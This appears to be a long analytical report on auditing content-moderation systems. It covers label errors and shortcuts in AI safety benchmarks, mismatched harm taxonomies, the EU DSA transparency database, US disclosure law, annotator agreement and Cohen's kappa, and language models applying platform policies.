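The number of errors found can depend heavily on which model checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of Anthropic's dataset, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and found 191 errors. The researchers repeated the check with models from Meta and Anthropic. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for marking a label wrong.

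Wrong labels in a test can penalise a better model. Three newer models disagreed with the human label about 37% of the time on the full test portion, but 73% to 83% of the time on the 191 reported errors. If the errors are real, these models lost marks for preferring the better answer. This argument risks being circular, though, because language models may share tastes that people don't. Here too the repair came from outside researchers, who made one version of the test without the disputed items and another with repaired labels.

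Developers have a motive to find mistakes in the tests that their own products fail. Astroware AI built *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that checks users' requests before they reach a chatbot. After reviewing 1,420 of its apparent failures, the company attributed 51.5% to wrong labels in the tests. For its successor, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which checks a chatbot's answers, the developers reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version:

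| Cause of the apparent error | Share |
|---|---|
| The classifier was wrong | 66.6% |
| The test's label was wrong | 19.4% |
| The test followed a different policy | 18.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. I find the second review somewhat more credible, since the developers blamed their own model for most of the errors. But neither review gives the overall rate of wrong labels, because the developers looked only at items on which their classifier and the test disagreed. They would have missed any error the two shared.

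AI checkers may also be much worse outside English. While building *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware used a language model to check that harmful requests had kept their meaning in translation. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and another automatic check found accurate. An audit that relied on the model would have reported nearly all the Amharic data as mistranslated. After the trial, Astroware turned off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

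Even correct label changes can harm a classifier if they all go in one direction. *HaloGuard 2.0* relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe examples. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. A publisher who receives a long list of wrongly flagged items should therefore not retrain on those corrections alone.

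The disputed tests remain in use. *HaloGuard 1.0*, published five months after *CourtGuard*, still reports ToxicChat scores of 83.5 for the smaller version and 84.5 for the larger. That one-point difference means little if about 14% of the labels are wrong.

### When a test contains a clue to the answer

A test can also mislead when all its labels are right. MSSBench tests whether AI models notice danger in a picture. One part, called "chat", pairs a user's question with photographs of different scenes. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. In one photograph the view is from a safe spot above a rail yard, and in the other the user is standing on the track.

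In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) noticed that the unsafe photographs tended to be larger files with more pixels. They wrote a rule that called a scene unsafe if the image's longest side was over 640 pixels. The rule ignores what the picture shows, yet it got 82.3% of the 1,200 cases right. Of the seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

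The commercial models apparently did not rely on image size for their scores. The auditors released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which guessing by image size does no better than chance. On that set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, Muse Spark 1.3 stayed at 81.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moved from 79.2% to 79.5%. The flaw matters more to a developer who trains a model on such pictures, or who takes a score of 80% as proof that a model understands danger.

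The auditors checked five other benchmarks and found none where image size gave away the answer in a comparable way. In one of them, HoliSafe, models could often tell safe cases from unsafe ones from the text of the request alone. The best model ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some requests reveal the danger in their wording, so this may be a fair part of the task, but it makes a high score weak evidence that the model can interpret the picture.

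The train photographs also show why a correct label may not protect anyone. The small model LFM2.5-VL-3B labelled the scene on the track as unsafe when told to judge its safety. When given only the user's question, it explained shutter speeds and did not mention the track.

### The same classifier under different taxonomies

Two datasets can label the same comment differently because their taxonomies differ, even if the annotators of both were careful. Suppose that 100 comments include 10 threats and 20 harmless remarks with swear words, and a classifier flags all 30. Its precision and recall are 100% under a taxonomy that forbids both threats and swearing. The same flags have a precision of only 33% under a taxonomy that forbids only threats.

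The full results of OpenAI's 2022 comparison with Perspective API give real examples. The scores are again areas under the precision–recall curve. An asterisk means that OpenAI could only approximately match the categories for that score.

| Test data | Category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public set | Sexual | 0.87* | 0.97 |
| | Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
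| | Harassment | 0.39* | 0.62 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Identity hate | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | Insult | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | Obscene | 0.95 | 0.84* |
| | Threat | 0.75 | 0.61* |
| | Toxic | 0.98 | 0.93* |
| TweetEval | Hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | Offensive | 0.79* | 0.70* |
| Stormfront | Hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Reddit | Sexual | 0.90* | 0.94* |

Each classifier did better in most of the categories labelled under its own company's taxonomy, which Markov and colleagues found unsurprising. OpenAI's taxonomy, for example, has no general category for "toxic" comments, so its classifier was never trained to detect them as a single group.

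Definitions are probably only part of the explanation. The two companies' test sets also contain different kinds of text, and a classifier tends to do better on text like its training data. OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data, which should have helped its classifier on Jigsaw's test. The fairest comparison may be on hate in TweetEval and Stormfront, which came from other researchers. OpenAI's classifier did better by five points on TweetEval and three on Stormfront. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, but outsiders can repeat the comparison on the public data.

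The same problem affects newer classifiers. In the tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 0.94 on XSTest and 0.50 on BeaverTails. The policies behind the labels explain only part of the gap, since XSTest mostly measures whether a system wrongly objects to safe requests, and the auditors disputed many of the BeaverTails labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of classifiers from the Chinese developer Qwen, contains a clearer case. The classifier WildGuard-7B agreed well with the labels in the Aegis dataset but was too strict for OpenAI's 2022 dataset.

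Qwen responded by adding a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. A tester can count controversial items as unsafe when a dataset follows a strict policy, which gave a better match on Aegis, or as safe when it follows a lenient one. This makes the disagreement visible, but it also lets a developer pick whichever setting gives the higher score. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which developers train a classifier on one policy and test it on others with different categories. The paper notes that developers usually train and test under a single policy, so nobody learns how the classifier performs when the rules change.

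When two taxonomies differ, neither set of labels is necessarily wrong, so the publisher has nothing obvious to correct. It can, however, state which policy its labels follow. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, published in October 2025, still used the company's 2022 set to compare models. The gpt-oss-safeguard model, which classifies text according to a policy the user writes, scored 82.9% on that set. This score measures how well the model applied one company's policy from three years earlier.

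### Comparing whole policies

Outsiders can also compare policies without any labelled data. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the largest such comparison covered here, extracted risks by hand from 16 policies published by nine AI companies and from eight regulatory frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China. It sorted the resulting 314 specific types of risk into 45 groups, then 16, and finally four: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

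With a common list of this kind, a critic can check whether a company mentions a risk that other companies or governments do. A missing entry isn't necessarily an error, because the company may have decided to allow the content or may think a broader clause covers it. The text of the policy often doesn't show which. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the same list into a benchmark to test how models behave.

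*Poly-Guard* (2025) found a gap between what policies forbid and what classifiers can detect. It tested a range of safety classifiers on items written from official policies, including Instagram's. The average F1 score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. These classifiers were not Instagram's own, so the result doesn't measure how well Instagram enforces its rules. But a smaller platform that copied Instagram's policy and used one of these classifiers could hardly enforce the rule against identity misrepresentation automatically.

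### Good averages and the groups they hide

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. When the auditors changed only the group named in each sentence, the models still missed more hate against women than against other groups, a weakness researchers had documented in older classifiers in 2021. Giving the models HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reduce the gap.

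The models also seemed to raise more false alarms for some groups than for others, but the auditors found that this second apparent bias came from the make-up of the benchmark. Without the swapped sentences, an outsider could not have told that the test had produced it.

Differences between languages can be larger. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor, and may have a commercial interest in showing that existing systems fail, but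 the test suites are public, so others can check the result.

They also warn against publishing only false positives. A system that can't process Arabic and flags nothing in it will produce no false positives for Arabic speakers, so it will look good by that measure even though it leaves them without protection.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Outsiders have a harder time finding errors when the law forbids them to see the test items. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a free classifier for approved organisations that estimates whether a new image, including one made with AI, shows child sexual abuse. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for it, a document that describes how a model works, how its makers tested it and where it fails.

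Model cards are common for other AI models, but almost no child-safety tools have them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* gives an economic reason. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who want reliable performance figures before choosing one, while only a few suppliers sell child-safety tools. Companies also fear criticism and legal liability if they admit that their systems miss abused children.

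OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) says early users also reported good results. Reviewers at one company, fal, confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. Another company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These two figures can't be compared because fal's is a kind of precision and SafetyKit's is a kind of recall.

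The card also breaks down performance by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. Per 1,000 abuse images, it would miss about 387 of those tagged as Black and 97 to 155 in each of the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is far more likely to go undetected.

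Outsiders learned this without seeing any of the images. Organisations that use the classifier can avoid treating unflagged images as safe and add other checks or human review. Researchers and funders know where to look for improvements. Other suppliers can compare themselves with this figure, but most have published nothing, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs.

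The figures don't explain the gap. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, but the images tagged as Black might also have differed in age, lighting or type of abuse. Outsiders can't look at the images to find out, because possessing such material is a crime in most places. For the same reason, they can't check whether the abuse labels and racial tags are correct, or test the classifier on a fresh sample. The racial tags are a concern because they use US racial categories, which don't measure how a child looks in a photograph.

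An organisation with lawful access could do these checks. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American non-profit that receives reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases, so a separate body with its own collection would be a more independent judge. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other classifiers may perform quite differently on the British government's Child Abuse Image Database.

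Rodriguez and colleagues credited OpenAI with making the disparity visible and said it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Their article reports no correction, but it appeared only eight days after the card, too soon to expect one. OpenAI also depends on other organisations for its data, so it may be unable to close the disparity alone.

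## What have published records of moderation decisions shown?

Unlike labelled datasets, moderation records show what a platform did to people's posts, but they usually leave out the posts themselves. A reader may learn only that a platform removed a comment as harmful speech, and can't look at the comment to dispute the decision.

For years, platforms published little more than totals covering six months or longer, which made individual decisions hard to study (Kaushal et al., *Automated Transparency*, 2024). The European Union now requires platforms to publish a record of each decision.

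### The EU's database

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, requires hosting services to give users a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict content or accounts. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Article 17 requires the statement to include the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, and the user's options for redress. Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that platforms must first remove personal data, and that the database contains neither the redress options nor the moderated content.

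The largest platforms began submitting statements in September 2023, and smaller ones had to do so from February 2024. In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Most of them have little to do with speech. *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, a developer's page of monthly totals, attributes hundreds of millions of statements a month to Google Shopping, which files one when it delists a product.

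Suppose a user reports the comment "Northlanders are too lazy to hold down a job" and the platform removes it. The table lists the main fields of the platform's statement, as the European Commission's *API and Schema* defines them, with entries the platform might choose.

| Field | Required? | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | At least one, on visibility, payments, service or account | Content removed |
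| Facts relied on | Yes, in free text | "A user reported the comment and a reviewer found a violation" |
| Ground | Yes | Against the platform's terms (the alternative is "illegal") |
| Clause and explanation | Yes, in free text | "Hateful conduct: attacks a protected group" |
| Also illegal? | No | Blank |
| Category | Yes, from a list | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Keyword | No | Blank |
| Type of content | Yes | Text |
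| Language | No | Blank |
| Countries affected | Yes | All EU members |
| Dates of posting and decision | Yes | 3 November, 4 November |
| Source of the case | Yes | Notification |
| Automated detection, automated decision | Yes | No, not automated |

The platform could have filed the same statement if the user had written "My grandfather used to say that Northlanders are lazy", so a critic can't tell from the record whether the policy excuses quotation.

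Anyone can search the statements for six months and download the daily files for 18 months. After that, only aggregate statistics are public.

### The first hundred days

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Nearly all cited the platform's own terms rather than the law, except at X, which marked all its statements as concerning illegal content.

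The categories were often too vague to show which rule a platform had applied. On five of the eight platforms, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, age limits, language requirements and forbidden goods. Optional keywords could have distinguished these, but only four platforms used any. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword, but it was always "other", because the company had not finished matching its rules to the list of keywords. None of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content. Trujillo and colleagues presume that platforms skipped this field only because it was optional, since most can already detect the language.

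The figures on automation were no easier to interpret. TikTok marked 92% of its decisions as fully automated and X marked none, although X stated in its transparency report that it took 74% of its actions on accounts by automated means. Meta reported that Facebook had automatically removed 46.7 million items in about five months, or 94% of the ordinary posts it removed, yet none of Facebook's statements described a decision as fully automated. Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because its staff check samples of the system's work, but a reader who took the database at face value would conclude that a person was involved in every Facebook removal.

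X's statements were the least credible. X classified 99.8% of the moderated content as "synthetic media", a category meant for content such as AI-generated images. Its statements also implied that staff had made every decision without automation, and on the same day the content appeared.

The Commission's headline figure is that 43% of recent decisions were fully automated. These differences make it hard to use, because it depends on how each platform interprets "fully" and on how many products the marketplaces delisted.

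### Two counts of the same decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to publish periodic reports with totals. Since these should describe the same decisions as the database, outsiders can check one against the other without seeing any content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

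| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Not all the gaps run in the same direction. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat had 1.76 million statements in the database but only 2,961 actions in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or workflows produce the two sets of figures, at least at X, which had some of the best reports of the eight platforms but the worst database entries. If so, carelessness is a more likely explanation than concealment, but the figures aren't enough to establish either.

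Several of the earlier problems remained. X still labelled almost all its decisions as involving no automation, and Meta still labelled none as fully automated. The act requires submission "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

The periodic reports include one number that Meta's voluntary reports lack, the recall of automated moderation. The EU's template covers both recall and precision, and Facebook reported 0.52 for recall and 0.96 for precision. Taken literally, the recall figure means that Facebook's systems miss nearly half of the violations they should catch. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for ads, which looks more like a difference in method than in performance. Outsiders would need to know how each company drew its sample before comparing any of these figures. Only Facebook and Instagram gave these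 figures for all 24 official EU languages.

### Did the format change in response?

The Commission revised the database's format on 1 July 2025. FOSDEM's *Unlocking Transparency in Platforms' Content Moderation Activities* (2025), slides from a talk about software for analysing the database, describes the new format as the result of an open consultation with civil society groups, researchers and companies. The main purpose of the revision was to give the database and the periodic reports the same categories. The Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that the shared categories make consistency checks possible at scale.

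But the revision left out two of the changes researchers had wanted most. In their first audit, Trujillo and colleagues had asked the Commission to make the keyword compulsory and to separate actions against accounts from actions against posts. The keyword is still optional, and the list of content types still has no entry for accounts. As a result, Meta gave the content type as "other" in more than three-quarters of its statements in late 2025, and all of those statements concerned accounts.

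The Commission also renamed the vague category "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which may have made matters worse. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that any breach of a platform's rules is by definition a violation of its terms. A platform that removes a scam can therefore truthfully choose either "scams and/or fraud" or the catch-all, and the format has no rule for choosing between them. The pornography category is gone, and "nudity" and "adult sexual material" are now optional keywords under the catch-all, so a platform that leaves the keyword blank can report removing a nude photograph without mentioning nudity. In the Commission's count of September 2026, platforms reported the catch-all more often than any other category.

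Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the categories, and it assigned the catch-all more often than any other. This is weaker evidence, because when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about 30% of the model's assignments matched the researcher's own, and only 12% did for the catch-all. Ranucci and colleagues also cite an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that over 99.8% of statements involve a breach of the platform's terms, and they treat it as a measure of how often platforms use the catch-all. But the estimate appears to describe the ground for the decision, which is a separate field from the category. For example, nearly all of Pinterest's early statements cited its terms, but the usual category was pornography.

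### Before and after a ban

A different kind of dataset is better suited to studying the effects of moderation decisions. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 moderation actions between 2015 and 2023, nearly all of them against communities on the discussion site Reddit. It contains the text of about 38.7 million messages from 339,000 users, who are identified by pseudonyms.

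For each action, researchers can compare what the affected users wrote in the three months before and after it. If Reddit only "quarantined" a community (added a warning and made it harder to find), the comparison covers activity inside that community. Members can't post in a banned community, so the collection follows them elsewhere on Reddit or, in two cases, to a similar site called Voat.

The effects varied by community. After Reddit quarantined the forums, active users fell by 24% in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and by 68% in r/Braincels. Reddit banned r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse on the same day in June 2020. Former members of r/The_Donald then wrote 28% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit, while former members of r/ChapoTrapHouse wrote about as many as before.

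Some of these declines would probably have happened anyway. The collection includes only people who had posted at least ten messages in the community during the previous three months, and some people in any such group will lose interest over the next three. It has no comparison groups from communities that Reddit left alone, though Cerulli and colleagues suggest that researchers add them. It also overrepresents famous cases that others had already studied.

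Critics of the policy may find the messages from before each action more useful than the effects. Reddit banned seven of the communities in the collection on that same day in 2020. Anyone can read what their members wrote before the ban, compare it with the rules of the time and judge whether Reddit treated the communities alike. The EU's database contains far more decisions but doesn't allow this comparison.

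### Compelled disclosure in the United States

American states have met constitutional objections when trying to require less than the EU does. California's AB 587, signed in 2022, required social media companies to post their policies on hate speech and misinformation and to report on enforcement twice a year. X sued, and Roth, in *X wins block california content moderation law ab 587*, reports that in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that the reporting duty probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Schrupp, in *Musk Legal Victory to Pause California Misinformation, Hate Speech Reporting Law*, writes that the court was concerned that companies would have to give opinions on contentious matters, such as what counts as hate speech. The court ordered a preliminary injunction against parts of the law.

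New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, signed in December 2024, has fared better in court and still stands. It applies to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million and sets fines of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X sued again, but Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026 without leave to amend the complaint, according to *Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

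Opponents of such laws argue that the state may not choose a subject and make a private company talk about it. FIRE, a civil liberties group, objects in *Volokh v. James* that a separate New York law on hateful conduct "compels platforms to speak, on a subject of the state's choosing". Cronan's answer to this argument was that a company's policy involves judgment but a description of the policy is a fact. He compared it with a burger's calorie count, which is factual even though Burger King decides what to cook. In June 2026, New York's highest court found that the hateful conduct law was unlikely to violate the First Amendment because companies need not adopt the state's definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026).

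The calorie comparison works well for the text of a policy but is less convincing for a count of "hate speech" removals, because two companies could count the same posts differently without either being wrong. The EU's experience also suggests that a disclosure law can produce very little information if companies are allowed to file most decisions under "other". Cronan accepted that New York's law would help people make informed choices about social media, but that will depend on how specific the companies' answers are.

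### Reading a policy without the content

Even so, records without content can show a good deal about how a company applies its policy, including how severe its usual penalty is. In the first 100 days, 57% of Facebook's statements concerned restrictions on accounts, compared with about 1% of TikTok's. The records can also show whether a company applies its rules to old material. At Pinterest in late 2025, the median time between the creation of content and the decision was 372 days. Pinterest may have been rescanning its archive with a new rule or classifier, or it may just have been slow.

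If every platform carefully filled in the optional field "also illegal", outsiders could see how much lawful content each platform's policy removes, which matters to free-speech advocates. Snapchat, the only one of the eight platforms to use the field systematically, marked 28.9% of its actions for breaches of its terms as also involving illegal content. The content in the remaining cases may have been lawful, or Snapchat may not have checked.

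Trends are harder to interpret. A jump in one category might mean that a company has started to enforce a new rule, but in July 2025 it might only reflect the new format. Platforms also file statements only when they restrict something, so the database has no record of complaints they rejected and contains little evidence for people who think a policy is too lenient.

The records also don't show whether a decision was right. Appeals give some indication. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This is not the error rate for all decisions, because users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The dispute bodies often lack the content too. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms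 could not or would not supply the material it needed to review the decision. Researchers can apply for access to the content under another part of the DSA.

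## How far can a written guideline settle what label an item gets?

A critic who has the removed post, the policy and the annotation guideline may still be unable to tell which label is right. OpenAI's published definitions, for example, left it unclear how to label the grandfather's remark about lazy Northlanders. A longer guideline could settle that case, for instance by stating that a quotation without commentary counts as hateful. But guideline writers can't foresee every sentence, and some researchers don't want a rule to decide the label, because they are studying how people's opinions differ.

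### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims for annotation. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one belief set out in the guideline, regardless of their own views. A platform needs this kind of labelling to enforce its policy. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as in a survey. Most dataset makers had chosen neither aim, so their labels neither follow a rule consistently nor give a clear picture of opinion.

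To show the difference, the researchers divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all label the same 200 tweets. The last column shows agreement corrected for chance, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
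| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Providing the short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions. This was one small experiment, but it suggests that publishing a brief definition while keeping the guideline secret does little to help outsiders predict a company's labels.

The two aims are open to different criticism. With a published prescriptive guideline, people can "review, challenge and disagree with the formulated belief", as Röttger and colleagues put it. They can also report items it doesn't cover. If annotators disagree, either somebody misapplied the guideline or it needs work, so the publisher has something to fix.

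If the aim is descriptive, no sincere answer counts as wrong, so useful criticism is mostly about which annotators the publisher chose. Capturing a representative range of views may take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because a careless answer looks the same as an unusual opinion.

Reviewers can agree closely on how to apply a bad rule. For example, reviewers trained on Facebook's 2017 slides could have agreed perfectly that the company's rules protected white men but not black children.

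### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading for rare harms, for much the same reason that accuracy is. Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label 1,000 posts.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **A: hateful** | 5 | 5 |
| **A: not hateful** | 5 | 985 |

They agree on 990 posts, or 99%. But they would also agree on most posts if each picked ten at random to call hateful. Each would then call 1% of posts hateful, so the probability that both call a given post "hateful" is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the probability that both call it "not hateful" is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9802.

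Perfect agreement would exceed chance by 1 − 0.9802 = 0.0198. These annotators exceeded it by 0.99 − 0.9802 = 0.0098. Cohen's kappa is the second figure divided by the first, or about 0.49. In general:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The same 99% agreement can produce very different values:

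| 1,000 posts | Both say hateful | Only A | Only B | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate is common | 495 | 5 | 5 | 495 | 0.98 |
| Hate is rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 985 | 0.49 |
| B never says hateful | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media comments to track harms from AI, gives a real example of the last case. It reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets in which one annotator gave every item the same label, although raw agreement was high.

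When hate is rare, the two annotators flag 15 posts between them but agree on only five. A classifier trained on A's labels would get ten examples of hate, and B would reject half of them. Real harms can be much rarer. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. At the lower rate, two annotators could each flag 17 of 100,000 prompts, have none in common and still agree on 99.97% of all the prompts.

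Statisticians dispute whether kappa is too harsh in such cases. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that the formula for chance agreement treats every rating as if it were a random guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that any measure will have trouble showing high reliability when the items are very alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, would be about 0.99 in the rare-hate example. It is that high because most posts are easy to label, but people threatened by the rare hateful posts would learn more from kappa.

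Kappa can also be misleading. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, even though the scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. A publisher could avoid much of the argument by releasing the four counts for each category, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

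Kappas are also hard to compare when a harm is more common in one sample than in another. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, checked AI models against native speakers on 300 videos from France, Italy and Sweden. The best model reached a kappa of 0.42 overall and did better in Italy than in France. But harmful and harmless videos were about equally common in the Italian sample and split roughly one to four in the French one, and that imbalance lowers kappa by itself. Agreeing on the type of harm was harder than agreeing on whether a video was harmful, with only 29% agreement on the exact main type. A platform that punishes nudity and suggestive content differently would need better agreement than that.

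### OpenAI's labelling audits

In 2022, OpenAI used calibration sessions and audits prescriptively, to make annotators apply its instructions consistently. Auditors checked 20 items in each category. The ten that annotators had labelled undesired revealed false positives, and the ten high-scoring ones gave an idea of what annotators had missed. Suppose that, for self-harm, auditors uphold eight of the ten undesired labels and find six real cases among the high-scoring items. If annotators had caught four of those six and wrongly flagged none of the other high-scoring items, they have 12 correct flags, two false positives and two misses across all 20 items. Precision and recall are both 12 out of 14, so the F1 score is 0.86.

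For rare harms, this F1 score behaves much like kappa. If B were the auditor in the rare-hate example, A's precision and recall would both be 50%, giving an F1 score of 0.50, close to the kappa of 0.49. OpenAI also used separate scores to identify which categories annotators needed more training on.

The team also checked the training data for old mistakes. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged items where the model's score conflicted with the existing label, and auditors checked a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. If auditors check 100 of 1,000 flagged items and find 29 errors, the rule doesn't require relabelling, although about 260 errors probably remain among the other 900.

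With only ten items, annotators whose "undesired" labels are right only 80% of the time would get all ten right in about one audit in nine, though repeated audits would eventually reveal the problem. A more serious weakness is that the search for missed cases depends on the model. If annotators and the model both overlook a kind of abuse, it will appear in neither set of ten. Models trained on the two halves can also learn the same bias from the labels, such as the dialect bias found in public datasets, and will then fail to flag it.

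The auditors' labels also served as the correct answers, so the scores measure how closely annotators followed OpenAI's reading of its rules, not whether that reading was reasonable.

### Do models follow definitions or examples?

Companies increasingly use language models to annotate content, with the policy written into the prompt. A guideline then has to settle the label for models as well as people, and it may be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the social network Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's.

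ModerationBench contains 4,000 Bluesky posts: 1,000 random ones, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as violations, 1,000 similar ones that it had not labelled, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Models received either written instructions or ten examples of past decisions for each label. On the random posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of these posts were harmful, so the difference isn't meaningful. Using examples made one open model about 6.5 times slower, because it had to process the images in every example.

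Detail mattered more than the choice between instructions and examples. When the researchers added detailed rules to the bare definitions, models flagged roughly half as many random posts, and F1 scores rose by up to 25%. The rules may have prevented false alarms because they include exceptions. People in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues also needed more than a definition. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. They therefore could not test Bluesky's full guideline.

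Instructions may have less effect on a model trained for another policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own harm taxonomy, scored 0.14 on the random posts under that taxonomy and 0.24 when given Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model on which Meta based it scored 0.44.

Some posts were hard to label even with the whole policy at hand. When two of the researchers labelled the benchmark, their kappa was 0.813. About 30% of the posts were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of the random ones, so this level of agreement might not hold for ordinary traffic. They then judged which decision was better on posts where two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.27. One example was a crude insult aimed at Christ and the reader, which Gemma labelled "intolerance" and Qwen labelled "rude". One researcher preferred Gemma's label and the other accepted both. Low agreement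 is expected on posts selected for being difficult, but a publisher looking for gaps in its guideline could usefully show them to outsiders.

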